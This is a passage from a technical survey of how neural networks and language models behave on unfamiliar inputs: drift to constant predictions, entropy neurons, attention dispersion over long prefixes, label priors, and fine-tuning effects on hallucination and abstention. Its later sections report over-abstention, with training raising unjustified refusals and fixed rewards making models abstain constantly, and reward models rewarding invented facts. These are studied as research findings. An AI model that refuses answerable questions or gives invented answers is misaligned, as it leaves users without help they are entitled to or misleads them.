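They then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the constant solution, or the squared distance for models trained with squared error. The experiments used convolutional networks and a transformer on eight datasets, which included corrupted photographs, sketches and skin lesions. Predictions generally came closer to the constant as the score rose. Some models predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and their standard deviations grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the drift isn't just all outputs shrinking to zero. However, the classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so its constant solution is uniform, and results from a classifier trained on it can't distinguish drift towards the label frequencies from drift towards uniformity.

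The proposed mechanism is that training makes the weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar input produces internal representations that line up less well with those directions, so the signal gets weaker from layer to layer. The bias terms, constants added at each layer, don't depend on the input, so they make up more of the output as the signal weakens. When the researchers calculated what the last layers would output with no signal, the result was close to the constant solution.

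Suppose 70% of training labels are A and 30% are B, and the network's biases alone give those probabilities. A familiar example of B adds 5 to B's logit, which raises B's probability to 0.98. If an unfamiliar example of B adds only 1, the probability is 0.54, and if it adds nothing, the probability is 0.30.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial images, which an algorithm had altered to mislead a digit classifier, produced larger representations than normal images, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a model that estimated age from faces, predictions moved towards the constant when the images were blurred but away from it when they had speckled noise. The model predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus strengthen a feature the network uses and make its predictions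 more extreme.

The evidence on text is limited. The only text model in the study was DistilBERT, a small transformer, which classified Amazon reviews from new groups of users. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model got wrong. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had shown that classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes even when the inputs are familiar. This selection alone could therefore produce some of the drift.

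The constant solution depends on the loss, so a designer can choose it to some extent. In one experiment, a model predicted the reward for each possible action, with 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any given class earns −3.5 on average, so the best action without seeing the input is to abstain. The model abstained more often as images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in its training data.

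### Different directions, different distances

The two results are about different ways of leaving the training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write the logit of class *i*, leaving out the bias, as

‖*wᵢ*‖ · ‖*z*‖ · cos θ*ᵢ*

where *z* is the network's final activation, *wᵢ* is the weight vector for the class and θ*ᵢ* is the angle between them. Scaling an input up makes *z* longer and leaves its direction almost unchanged, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. An unfamiliar image of normal brightness tends to produce a shorter *z* that matches no class well, so the prediction is less confident.

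Hein and colleagues' own measurements fit this explanation. Their normally trained classifiers had the following mean confidence:

| Training data | Familiar test images | Unscaled noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| SVHN (10 classes) | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

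Confidence was lower on plain noise than on real images, as the drift hypothesis predicts. But it was still far above 0.10, the confidence of a uniform prediction over ten classes, so "cautious" here means only less confident than usual.

The scaling theorem is a poor guide to images, text and audio because their inputs have a limited range, as Pearce and colleagues argue. But a limited range doesn't guarantee caution. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled-up noise back to valid pixel values, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

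Rocha and colleagues also accept both results, and suggest that classifiers drift to a constant partly because the softmax keeps probabilities from growing without limit. But the softmax alone can't explain the drift, because the classifiers in the ReLU proof also have one and their probabilities go to 1.

Overconfidence can also occur without any extrapolation. Pearce and colleagues tested how well image classifiers' confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images, and estimated why the classifiers fell short of a perfect score. On average, 4.2 points of the shortfall came from unfamiliar images falling in regions of high confidence, or from training classes that overlapped. Another 7.4 points came from feature overlap, where the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same final activation as a familiar one, so no calculation on that activation can tell the two apart.

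Training can remove some of this overconfidence, but mainly on inputs like those it covers. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uniform predictions on noise. Its confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, but its confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100 hardly changed, at 0.76.

### What carries over to next-token prediction

None of these experiments measured next-token predictions, so extending their results to language models is mostly inference. The ReLU theorem doesn't apply. A language model looks up each token in a fixed table of vectors, called embeddings, so a token's vector can't be made 50 times larger in the input. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, the number of possible prefixes is finite, so no prefix is infinitely far from the training data. Attention also multiplies functions of the input together, so a transformer isn't piecewise linear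 even if it uses ReLU units.

Normalisation is a further obstacle, because most language models divide the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries before computing the logits. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13), so making the hidden state ten times longer has no effect on the prediction. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that this step confines a model's logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, and confirms it on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss. According to *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), final normalisation limits what the output layer receives, but normalisation inside the layers doesn't limit the running total that passes between them.

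Related evidence comes from regression. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that if an infinitely wide trained network has at least one normalisation layer, its average output stays bounded at any distance from the data. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In the paper's tests on small networks, outputs levelled off soon after inputs left the training range. The theorem limits only the size of the output, which can level off at a wrong value, and the bound gets looser as the training set grows.

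Bounded logits can still produce near-certainty if the bound is large enough. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer whose logits would all lie between −1 and 1 without a learned scale. With GPT-2's vocabulary, such a model could give no token a probability above about 0.015%, which is useless for predicting text, so the design adds the scale. With the same vocabulary, a token gets 99% if its logit is 15.4 above all the others. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) notes that in ordinary training the weights can keep growing and the logits can become very large. Many developers add a penalty to control this. A language model must be able to reach high confidence on familiar text, and normalisation doesn't prevent it from reaching high confidence after a strange prefix too.

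The closest equivalent to the ray in a language model is steering, in which researchers add a multiple α of some vector to the hidden state. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that in a simplified model without normalisation, the probability concentrates on one or a few tokens as α grows. The paper derives a separate limit for real transformers, which do normalise. If we add the vector just before the final normalisation, then once the added part is much longer than the original state, any larger α gives almost the same normalised sum. The prediction therefore settles at a fixed distribution, which may or may not be confident. Steering can also produce hidden states that no prefix would.

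Final normalisation also weakens the mechanism for caution, because it rescales a short hidden state to the standard length. However, it may not remove the mechanism entirely. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in small image networks with and without layer normalisation, plausibly because normalisation fixes the length of a representation but not its direction. If an unfamiliar prefix produces a hidden state that does not point towards any particular token, the logits can still be close together.

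If a language model reverted to its constant solution, it would predict the unigram distribution, which is far from uniform. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues found in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) that translation models output this distribution early in training, as the Pythia models did. Complete reversion would be cruder than n-gram backoff, which drops one word of context at a time. If its training text was mostly English, a model that had reverted completely would predict mostly English words even after a garbled page of French. A model that still recognised the language could fall back on French word frequencies instead.

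A model could revert completely to the token frequencies only if its constants contained them, and the evidence that they do is mixed. GPT-2 adds a bias vector just after the final normalisation. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed this vector and compared the model's average prediction on ordinary web text with the overall word frequencies. In the smallest GPT-2, the KL divergence between the two rose from 0.14 to 0.83, so the bias was responsible for much of the match. In the two largest versions, the divergence rose only to 0.17. Meister and colleagues found that the output bias in their translation models hardly changed during training, so those models had to store frequency elsewhere.

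Even in the smallest GPT-2, the bias wouldn't dominate the prediction after a strange prefix in the way Kang and colleagues describe. The normalised hidden state has about the same length after any prefix, so a weak original signal wouldn't be enough to make the bias dominate. The hidden state would have to change direction, for example through neurons that push predictions towards common tokens.

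## What inside a transformer raises or lowers its confidence?

A transformer keeps a hidden state for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of processing each position separately. Each of the MLP's thousands of neurons adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

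A neuron can lower the model's confidence by adding to the hidden state in a direction to which the unembedding gives almost no weight. The final normalisation rescales the whole state to a fixed length, so the addition shrinks the components that the unembedding does use. For example, normalisation turns a hidden state of (3, 0) into (1.41, 0). If a neuron first adds 5.2 to the second entry, the normalised state is (0.71, 1.22). If the unembedding uses only the first entry, this halves every logit.

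With three tokens, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats.

### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that real models contain neurons that work this way, called entropy neurons. Earlier researchers had noticed some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 whose output vectors were unusually long but had almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so a long vector that did nothing would probably have shrunk.

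The smallest GPT-2 has a 768-dimensional hidden state, and the unembedding almost erases about a dozen of those directions. Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the directions that are nearly erased.

To test the mechanism, they fixed a neuron's activity at its average value and measured how much the loss changed on ordinary web text. They then repeated the test with the normalisation factor frozen at its original value. Freezing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

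Similar neurons appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. About 80% of their effect came through normalisation in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The difference may partly come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. A small Pythia model trained with dropout had more directions that barely affected the unembedding's output than the same model trained without it.

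If entropy neurons shrank the logits to zero, a model with no output bias would give every token the same probability. But GPT-2 has an output bias that wouldn't shrink, and in the smallest version this bias accounts for much of the match between the model's predictions and word frequencies. Strong activity in that version's entropy neurons should therefore both flatten the prediction and push it towards common words. This is an inference from the architecture, not a measured result.

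### Token frequency neurons

A second group of neurons acts directly on token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues compared Pythia 410M's predictions on 10,000 tokens of web text with the unigram distribution, which is the overall frequency of each token in its training corpus. The model's predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution when their entropy was higher. This distribution is also the best prediction for a language model that has to make the same prediction in every context.

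This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model whose predictions became uniform when it was uncertain would show a similar one. The researchers measured the KL divergence from the token frequencies to the prediction, which is large whenever the prediction gives common tokens very little probability. With toy frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.96 nats for a confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 0.20 nats for a uniform prediction.

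In a more specific experiment on individual neurons, they took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the mean, which gives a direction in logit space. Adding *c* times this direction to the logits multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power *c*, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With *c* = 1 and the same toy frequencies, a prediction of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) becomes (0.32, 0.32, 0.37).

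The researchers then fixed each neuron's activity at its average, with and without holding the logits constant along this direction. For some neurons, holding the logits constant removed much of the change in loss, so these neurons act largely through token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues call them token frequency neurons and also found them in the smallest GPT-2 model and in Pythia 1B.

One of these neurons in Pythia 410M moves the prediction towards the unigram distribution by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. The researchers suggest that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so moving towards the unigram distribution can lower the probability of a token like "the".

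### Hedging on repeated text

Entropy neurons are most active when a model might be too confident, as it can be when text repeats. Induction heads, a type of attention head, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 100-token passages of web text, each twice in a row. During the second copy, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

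The researchers then capped one entropy neuron's activity at its first-pass average, and the model's entropy on the second pass fell by up to a further 70%. When they disabled three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activity dropped almost to its first-pass level. So the heads that make the model confident also activate a neuron that limits its confidence.

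This works as a hedge because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lowering the probability of the copied token from 0.999 to 0.95 raises the loss by 0.05 nats if the repetition continues. If the repetition stops and the remaining probability is all on the right token, the lower confidence reduces the loss by 3.9 nats. The hedge therefore lowers the average loss if repetitions stop more than about 1.3% of the time. The same neuron also helped on ordinary text. For example, it reduced the loss when GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes".

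*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) later found the same connection in larger models answering questions from a supplied document. On correct answers, disabling induction heads raised loss and entropy and made entropy neurons less active. Disabling the entropy neurons lowered entropy. A correct answer copied from the document can therefore have high entropy, which makes entropy a weak signal of whether an answer is made up.

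Entropy neurons can also change which answer a model ranks first, but rarely. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence left unfinished, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is", and always took the most likely next token. With 12 entropy neurons disabled, Phi-1.5 switched from "English" to "Japanese". Across all prompts where it had given neither the true answer nor the false one in the prompt, it switched to the false one in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the researchers disabled random neurons. It switched away from answers that came from its own knowledge in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

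### Confidence without normalisation

These experiments used web text, simple factual statements and questions with supporting documents. They show that transformers have a mechanism for making predictions flatter or more frequency-based, but they don't show that it operates after a prefix far from the training data.

An experiment that removed normalisation gives some evidence about less familiar text. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalisation layers of GPT-2 models with fixed scaling, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the models on web text to recover performance. Loss on text similar to the fine-tuning data rose only slightly, but the models became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats and calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Disabling the model's three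 strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, as expected from the account of how these neurons work. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the entropy neurons' lost effect explains only part of the overconfidence, since the other layers also received less regular inputs.

The largest model, GPT-2 XL, failed badly on some unfamiliar text without normalisation. Its average loss on the Pile was 130 nats, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The average fell to 2.40 after the researchers removed sequences containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning text, such as control characters. Since 99.9% of the tokens had losses below 49 nats, the rest must have averaged on the order of 100,000 nats, whereas a uniform prediction would have given a loss of 10.8.

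Without final normalisation, nothing limits the length of the final hidden state, so logits can become that extreme, much as in the ReLU networks that become certain along a ray. Final normalisation therefore protects a language model from the most extreme errors, though the model can still make confident mistakes. The test doesn't show how much of that protection comes from entropy neurons and how much from the limit on length.

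Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar properties. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) traced several open models on multiple-choice exam questions and found that the upper layers, not just the last one, keep adjusting confidence after the choice of answer has settled. They also improved calibration without reducing accuracy by shifting the residual stream along a small set of directions.

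### Attention thins out as the prefix grows

An overly long prefix affects the model earlier, where attention heads gather information. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that position and each earlier one. Each comparison gives an attention logit, and a softmax turns these logits into weights that add up to one. The head then outputs the weighted average of the positions' value vectors.

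In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove that this softmax can't stay focused on any single item as the number of items grows. If the attention logits all lie between *m* and *M*, then at the usual temperature of 1, the weight on any item among *n* is at most

exp(*M*) / (*n* · exp(*m*)) = exp(*M* − *m*) / *n*.

The numerator uses the highest possible logit, and the denominator uses the lowest for every item. If *M* and *m* don't depend on *n*, every weight shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

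The rest of the proof shows that a transformer's attention logits have such limits. A fixed vocabulary has finitely many input vectors, so they all lie within a bounded region. The MLPs are continuous functions, so they map one bounded region to another. Attention takes weighted averages, which stay within the region spanned by the vectors being averaged. The hidden states therefore stay bounded through every layer, however long the prefix is, and so do the queries, the keys and their dot products.

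The effect depends strongly on how far the top key's logit is above the others. If one key's logit is 10 higher than every other key's, that key gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 keys, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million.

Veličković and colleagues measured the range of attention logits in Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average range across heads was 5.7 logits. A head with that range could put at most about 7% of its attention on one of 4,000 tokens, and 0.3% on one of 100,000. But the widest range was 14.8, which would allow up to 96% on one of 100,000 tokens. In Gemma 7B, the widest was 32.7, so dispersion would never matter in practice for that head. The theorem covers all heads that attend to the whole prefix, but attention disperses at far shorter lengths in some heads than in others.

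The researchers also trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. They also tried lowering the attention temperature whenever attention was too spread out, but this raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%. Sharper attention can't help much if the wrong item has the highest logit.

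### Attention can also become too narrow

Other kinds of shift have the opposite effect. If the top item leads every other by at least Δ logits, its weight is at least

1 / (1 + (*n* − 1) · exp(−Δ)).

A longer prefix increases *n*, which spreads attention out, but an unusual input can increase Δ, which concentrates it.

Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. The training numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a test sequence contained the number 70, attention went almost entirely to that number, and the model judged the whole sequence by it. The researchers say a lead of about 4 logits is enough to cause this, but that is true only for short sequences. With a 4-logit lead over every other item, the top item receives at least 85% of the attention among 11 items,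 but the minimum falls to 58% among 40.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* reports a similar collapse in small transformers that predict a function's value from examples. As the query number moved outside the training range, the first layer's attention narrowed to the equivalent of about 1.8 tokens. This narrowing didn't fully explain the failure, because flattening the attention in a trained model didn't restore accuracy, and new models trained with flatter attention failed in much the same way.

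These networks convert a number to a vector by multiplying, so a large number produces a large vector and can produce a large attention logit. A language model's token vectors are fixed, so this need not happen there. Naim and colleagues also tested pretrained language models on the positive-number task. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B handled unusually large numbers but failed on sequences longer than those in its fine-tuning data. Llama 3.3 70B, which they prompted without fine-tuning, also handled unusual numbers better than longer sequences.

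### Diffuse attention can still give a confident prediction

Attention weights are distributed over positions in the prefix, while the prediction is distributed over the vocabulary, so uniform attention need not produce a uniform prediction. A head with perfectly even attention outputs the average of the value vectors, which still depends on what the prefix contains. For a long French text, this average could clearly indicate French.

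Diffuse attention can make a model confidently wrong. Suppose each token's value vector adds 4 to the logit of either answer A or answer B, and the only relevant token supports B. A head focused on that token gives B a probability of 0.98. If the head instead attends equally to all the tokens, and 70% of them support A, the logits are 2.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so the model gives A a probability of 0.83.

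A model can predict "States" after "United" without retrieving anything from thousands of tokens earlier, because the current token's own vector stays in the residual stream. Attention heads that strongly favour nearby tokens can also keep working.

Dispersion can still produce averages that give later layers hidden states unlike those they were trained on. *SharpDraft* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, cites an earlier result that longer prefixes can raise attention entropy beyond its range in training. Nothing guarantees that the model's prediction will be less confident when the hidden states are unfamiliar.

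### Log loss and remedies beyond the trained length

A model's log loss beyond its trained length depends largely on how it represents position. GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions, so it has no vector for position 1,025 and can't process a longer prefix. Most newer models use rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. These encodings can be computed for any position, but unless they are adjusted, log loss usually rises steeply once the prefix is much longer than those in training.

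A model's average log loss can stay low even when the model can't use the whole prefix. If failing to find a distant fact adds 5 nats to the loss on one token in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.005 nats. Retrieval tests are better at detecting such failures. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that a full-attention model's accuracy at finding one of several planted items fell from 92% on 16,000-token prefixes to 4% on 32,000-token prefixes.

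A common remedy is to multiply the attention logits by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the prefix length. Suppose the top key leads by 10 logits among 1,000 items. Among a million items, the logarithm is twice as large, so scaling raises the lead to 20 logits and the key's weight from 2% to 99.8%. In the retrieval test, this kind of scaling raised accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 4% to 97%. On a harder task that required tracking variables through the text, accuracy rose only from 5% to 18%.

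*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) found that logarithmic scaling works best if the model has it from the start of training, although adding it to a pretrained model also helps somewhat. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) adjusts the logits according to how far away each token is. It reports good validation loss on prefixes at least 16 times longer than those in training, without further training.

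Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the right amount of scaling depends on how many items have logits close to the highest. With too little scaling, the head can't separate the leading items from each other, while too much makes its entropy collapse so that it attends only to the top few. The best factor can therefore differ between heads, so using a single rule for all of them is a compromise.

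*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with entmax, a function that can give irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero. If only *k* items have nonzero weight, the entropy of attention can't exceed log *k*, however long the prefix is.

The open models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss use YaRN, a method that adjusts the rotary encodings for longer prefixes. *TabICLv2* (2026) explains that YaRN also changes the attention temperature with context length, using a fixed rule rather than a learned one. Gemma 3 and gpt-oss also limit many of their layers to a window of recent tokens. In those layers the number of competing items stops growing, so the dispersion theorem doesn't apply. Developers usually combine such changes with further training on long documents, which makes long prefixes part of the training distribution.

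## What does a fine-tuned model fall back on when a question is unfamiliar?

A short, fluent question in an ordinary form can still ask for something a model never learned. The wording then shows what kind of answer fits but not which one, so the model falls back on its label prior. In a base model, this prior depends heavily on the prompt and the label words. Fine-tuning can change it completely, for instance by making "I don't know" the most likely answer.

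### Measuring a label prior

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested which label a base model favors regardless of the review it is given. They showed GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review with their labels, then put "N/A" where the next review would go. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability after such a content-free input. If a real review gets 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative", dividing by the content-free probabilities of 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". On a task of sorting news into four topics, with no examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%.

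Random keystrokes also work as the content-free input. In a sentiment test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 74.2% when the correction used "N/A", and 79.3% when it used "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds". The model's preference after gibberish was therefore a useful estimate of its bias on real reviews.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was biased towards labels that appeared often in the prompt, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words on the web. In a task with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

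Inputs that look empty can still bias a model towards one answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, which pushes the model towards "entailment". Instead of empty-looking inputs, *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the task's own texts, and *Batch Calibration* averages the predictions over a batch of real questions.

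Label bias is still common in recent open models. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared label probabilities in 12 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 families, and found less bias in larger and instruction-tuned models. On one set of questions where yes and no were correct equally often, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model chose the same answer about 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the instruction-tuned version. Contextual calibration raised the base model's accuracy on these questions by 11.8 points, but lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points on four-choice exam questions. Corrections measured with one prompt format or model seldom worked for another, so a model's label prior depends on the prompt.

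In the most extreme cases, the model gives the same label to every input. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, including a post-trained Llama 3 and a Qwen3.5 base model, and always took the most likely token. When the labels were "circle" and "square", the models nearly always chose "circle" in 170 of 172 conditions. In 33 of 45 cases of this collapse, the model already favored the winning label without any examples in the prompt. Word frequency predicted the winning label in only 7 of the 14 cases where the two words clearly differed in frequency, so it explains less here than in GPT-3.

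A model that gives the same answer to every question can still assign probabilities that carry information about the input. Suppose the logit for "circle" is 3 above that for "square" when "circle" is right and 2 above it when "square" is right. The model always answers "circle", with a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Subtracting the average lead of 2.5 from the "circle" logit makes both answers right. This kind of correction restored accuracy in 36 of 45 cases where the model had collapsed to a single answer. In the other nine, the label probabilities held no usable information about the input.

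### The best blind guess

Fine-tuning gives a model new examples to fall back on. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the ones that matter are those the base model could not already answer. When a question is familiar, fine-tuning can build on the link the base model already has between the question and its answer. An unfamiliar question offers little to build on, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning which answers such questions usually get. The best guess that ignores the question is the optimal constant solution from the classifier experiments, computed over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples alone. In supervised fine-tuning, this is the distribution of answers in those examples.

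The researchers scored how unfamiliar each question was by giving it to the base model, Llama 2 7B, after a few examples. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, the score was the negative log probability of the right answer. They counted a question as unfamiliar if it scored above 0.36 nats, which corresponds to a probability below about 70%. On TriviaQA, which asks for short answers, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted it as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. The score therefore measures how poorly the base model answers a question, and a question with a high score need not look unusual.

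They then fine-tuned two models on MMLU. In one training set, the target answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

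The second fallback has an entropy of 0.69 nats, compared with 1.39 for the first, but it is a worse prediction if all four letters are equally likely to be right. If it gives B and C 49% each and the other two letters 1% each, its expected loss is 2.66 nats, nearly twice that of the uniform guess. Its lower entropy comes from the training labels, not from knowledge of the answer.

On TriviaQA, the researchers compared three training sets:

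- With the true answer as the target for every question, the model gave more and more invented answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it increasingly gave that reply instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random, its behaviour did not vary with how familiar a question was.

The random placement shows that seeing "I don't know" often is not enough. The model has to see it with questions it can't answer.

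### Newer tests of the account

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary instruction data. They broke each training response into claims and asked the base model about each claim several times to see whether it could recall it consistently. They then fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on versions of the data with different shares of known claims, each with the same 302 refusals, and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people.

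| Known claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims in the other biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in training was constant, so it can't explain the difference. But responses in the 0% version also contained fewer claims, and the researchers did not control for this.

Training on known claims made the model refuse more questions, but it also led to more unjustified refusals. In the paper's main comparison, the model's refusal rate on questions about made-up concepts rose from 43.9% to 66.3%, while the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%. The biographies also contained about half as many supported claims in total.

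Fine-tuning on unknown facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew, which the blind-guess account doesn't cover. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of known and unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. This accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

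New facts learned in fine-tuning interfere with old ones that have similar names. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which country each of a million invented places was in. When the names resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the names were random identifiers, it fell by four points at most. The names shouldn't have made a difference if fine-tuning merely taught the model to answer regardless of what it knows. This interference can occur in the same model as the effect Kang and colleagues describe, because it damages answers to familiar questions and theirs explains answers to unfamiliar ones.

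Many real questions are partly familiar, and Kang and colleagues say their account doesn't describe these well. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the split into known and unknown with a graded score and uses that score to weight the fine-tuning examples. The resulting model expressed uncertainty more appropriately on unknown questions, and its accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

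### When abstaining pays

Putting 98% probability on "I don't know" gives about the same entropy as putting 98% on an invented name, but only the invented name is a false statement. Log loss against the true answer doesn't distinguish them either, because both leave at most 2% for the true answer, a loss of at least 3.9 nats. A developer who wants the model to abstain therefore needs a score that treats abstentions and wrong answers differently.

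Reinforcement learning can provide one. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, a right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. With four options, a random guess averages

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75.

When a wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing is better than abstaining if abstaining also costs 3 points, but worse if abstaining earns 0. As MMLU questions became less familiar, models fine-tuned with the first reward increasingly guessed at random, while those fine-tuned with the second increasingly abstained by choosing a fifth option. The same difference appeared on TriviaQA.

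More generally, suppose the reward is *r* for a right answer, −*w* for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above (*a* + *w*)/(*r* + *w*). That threshold is 60% for the second reward and zero for the first, so under the first, answering is better even with a 1% chance of being right. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common rewards of +1, −1 and 0 set the threshold at 50%.

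Even with a sensible threshold, training may not reach the best policy. Many methods sample a group of answers to each question and reinforce those with above-average rewards. In *TruthRL* (2025), which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, abstentions became more common in groups where every attempted answer was wrong, and less common in groups that included a right one. But *KARL* (2026) reports that the same fixed rewards can make a model abstain constantly.

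Suppose a group of eight responses contains one right answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so training reinforces abstaining even though the model can sometimes answer. If it later abstains all eight times, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures theoretically and presents them as a caveat to proposals for penalising errors. *TIAR* varies the reward for abstaining by question, from +1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds.

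Long answers are harder to score, so developers often train a separate reward model to score them, and this model also falls back on a blind guess when an answer is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues found that if all the unfamiliar examples in its training data had high scores, the reward model scored unfamiliar answers highly whether or not they were right. Reinforcement learning could then reward invented facts. They avoided this by training the reward model on answers from its own base model, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar questions. With this more conservative reward model, 64% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with a standard reward model and 47% with supervised fine-tuning alone.

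### Refusal by default

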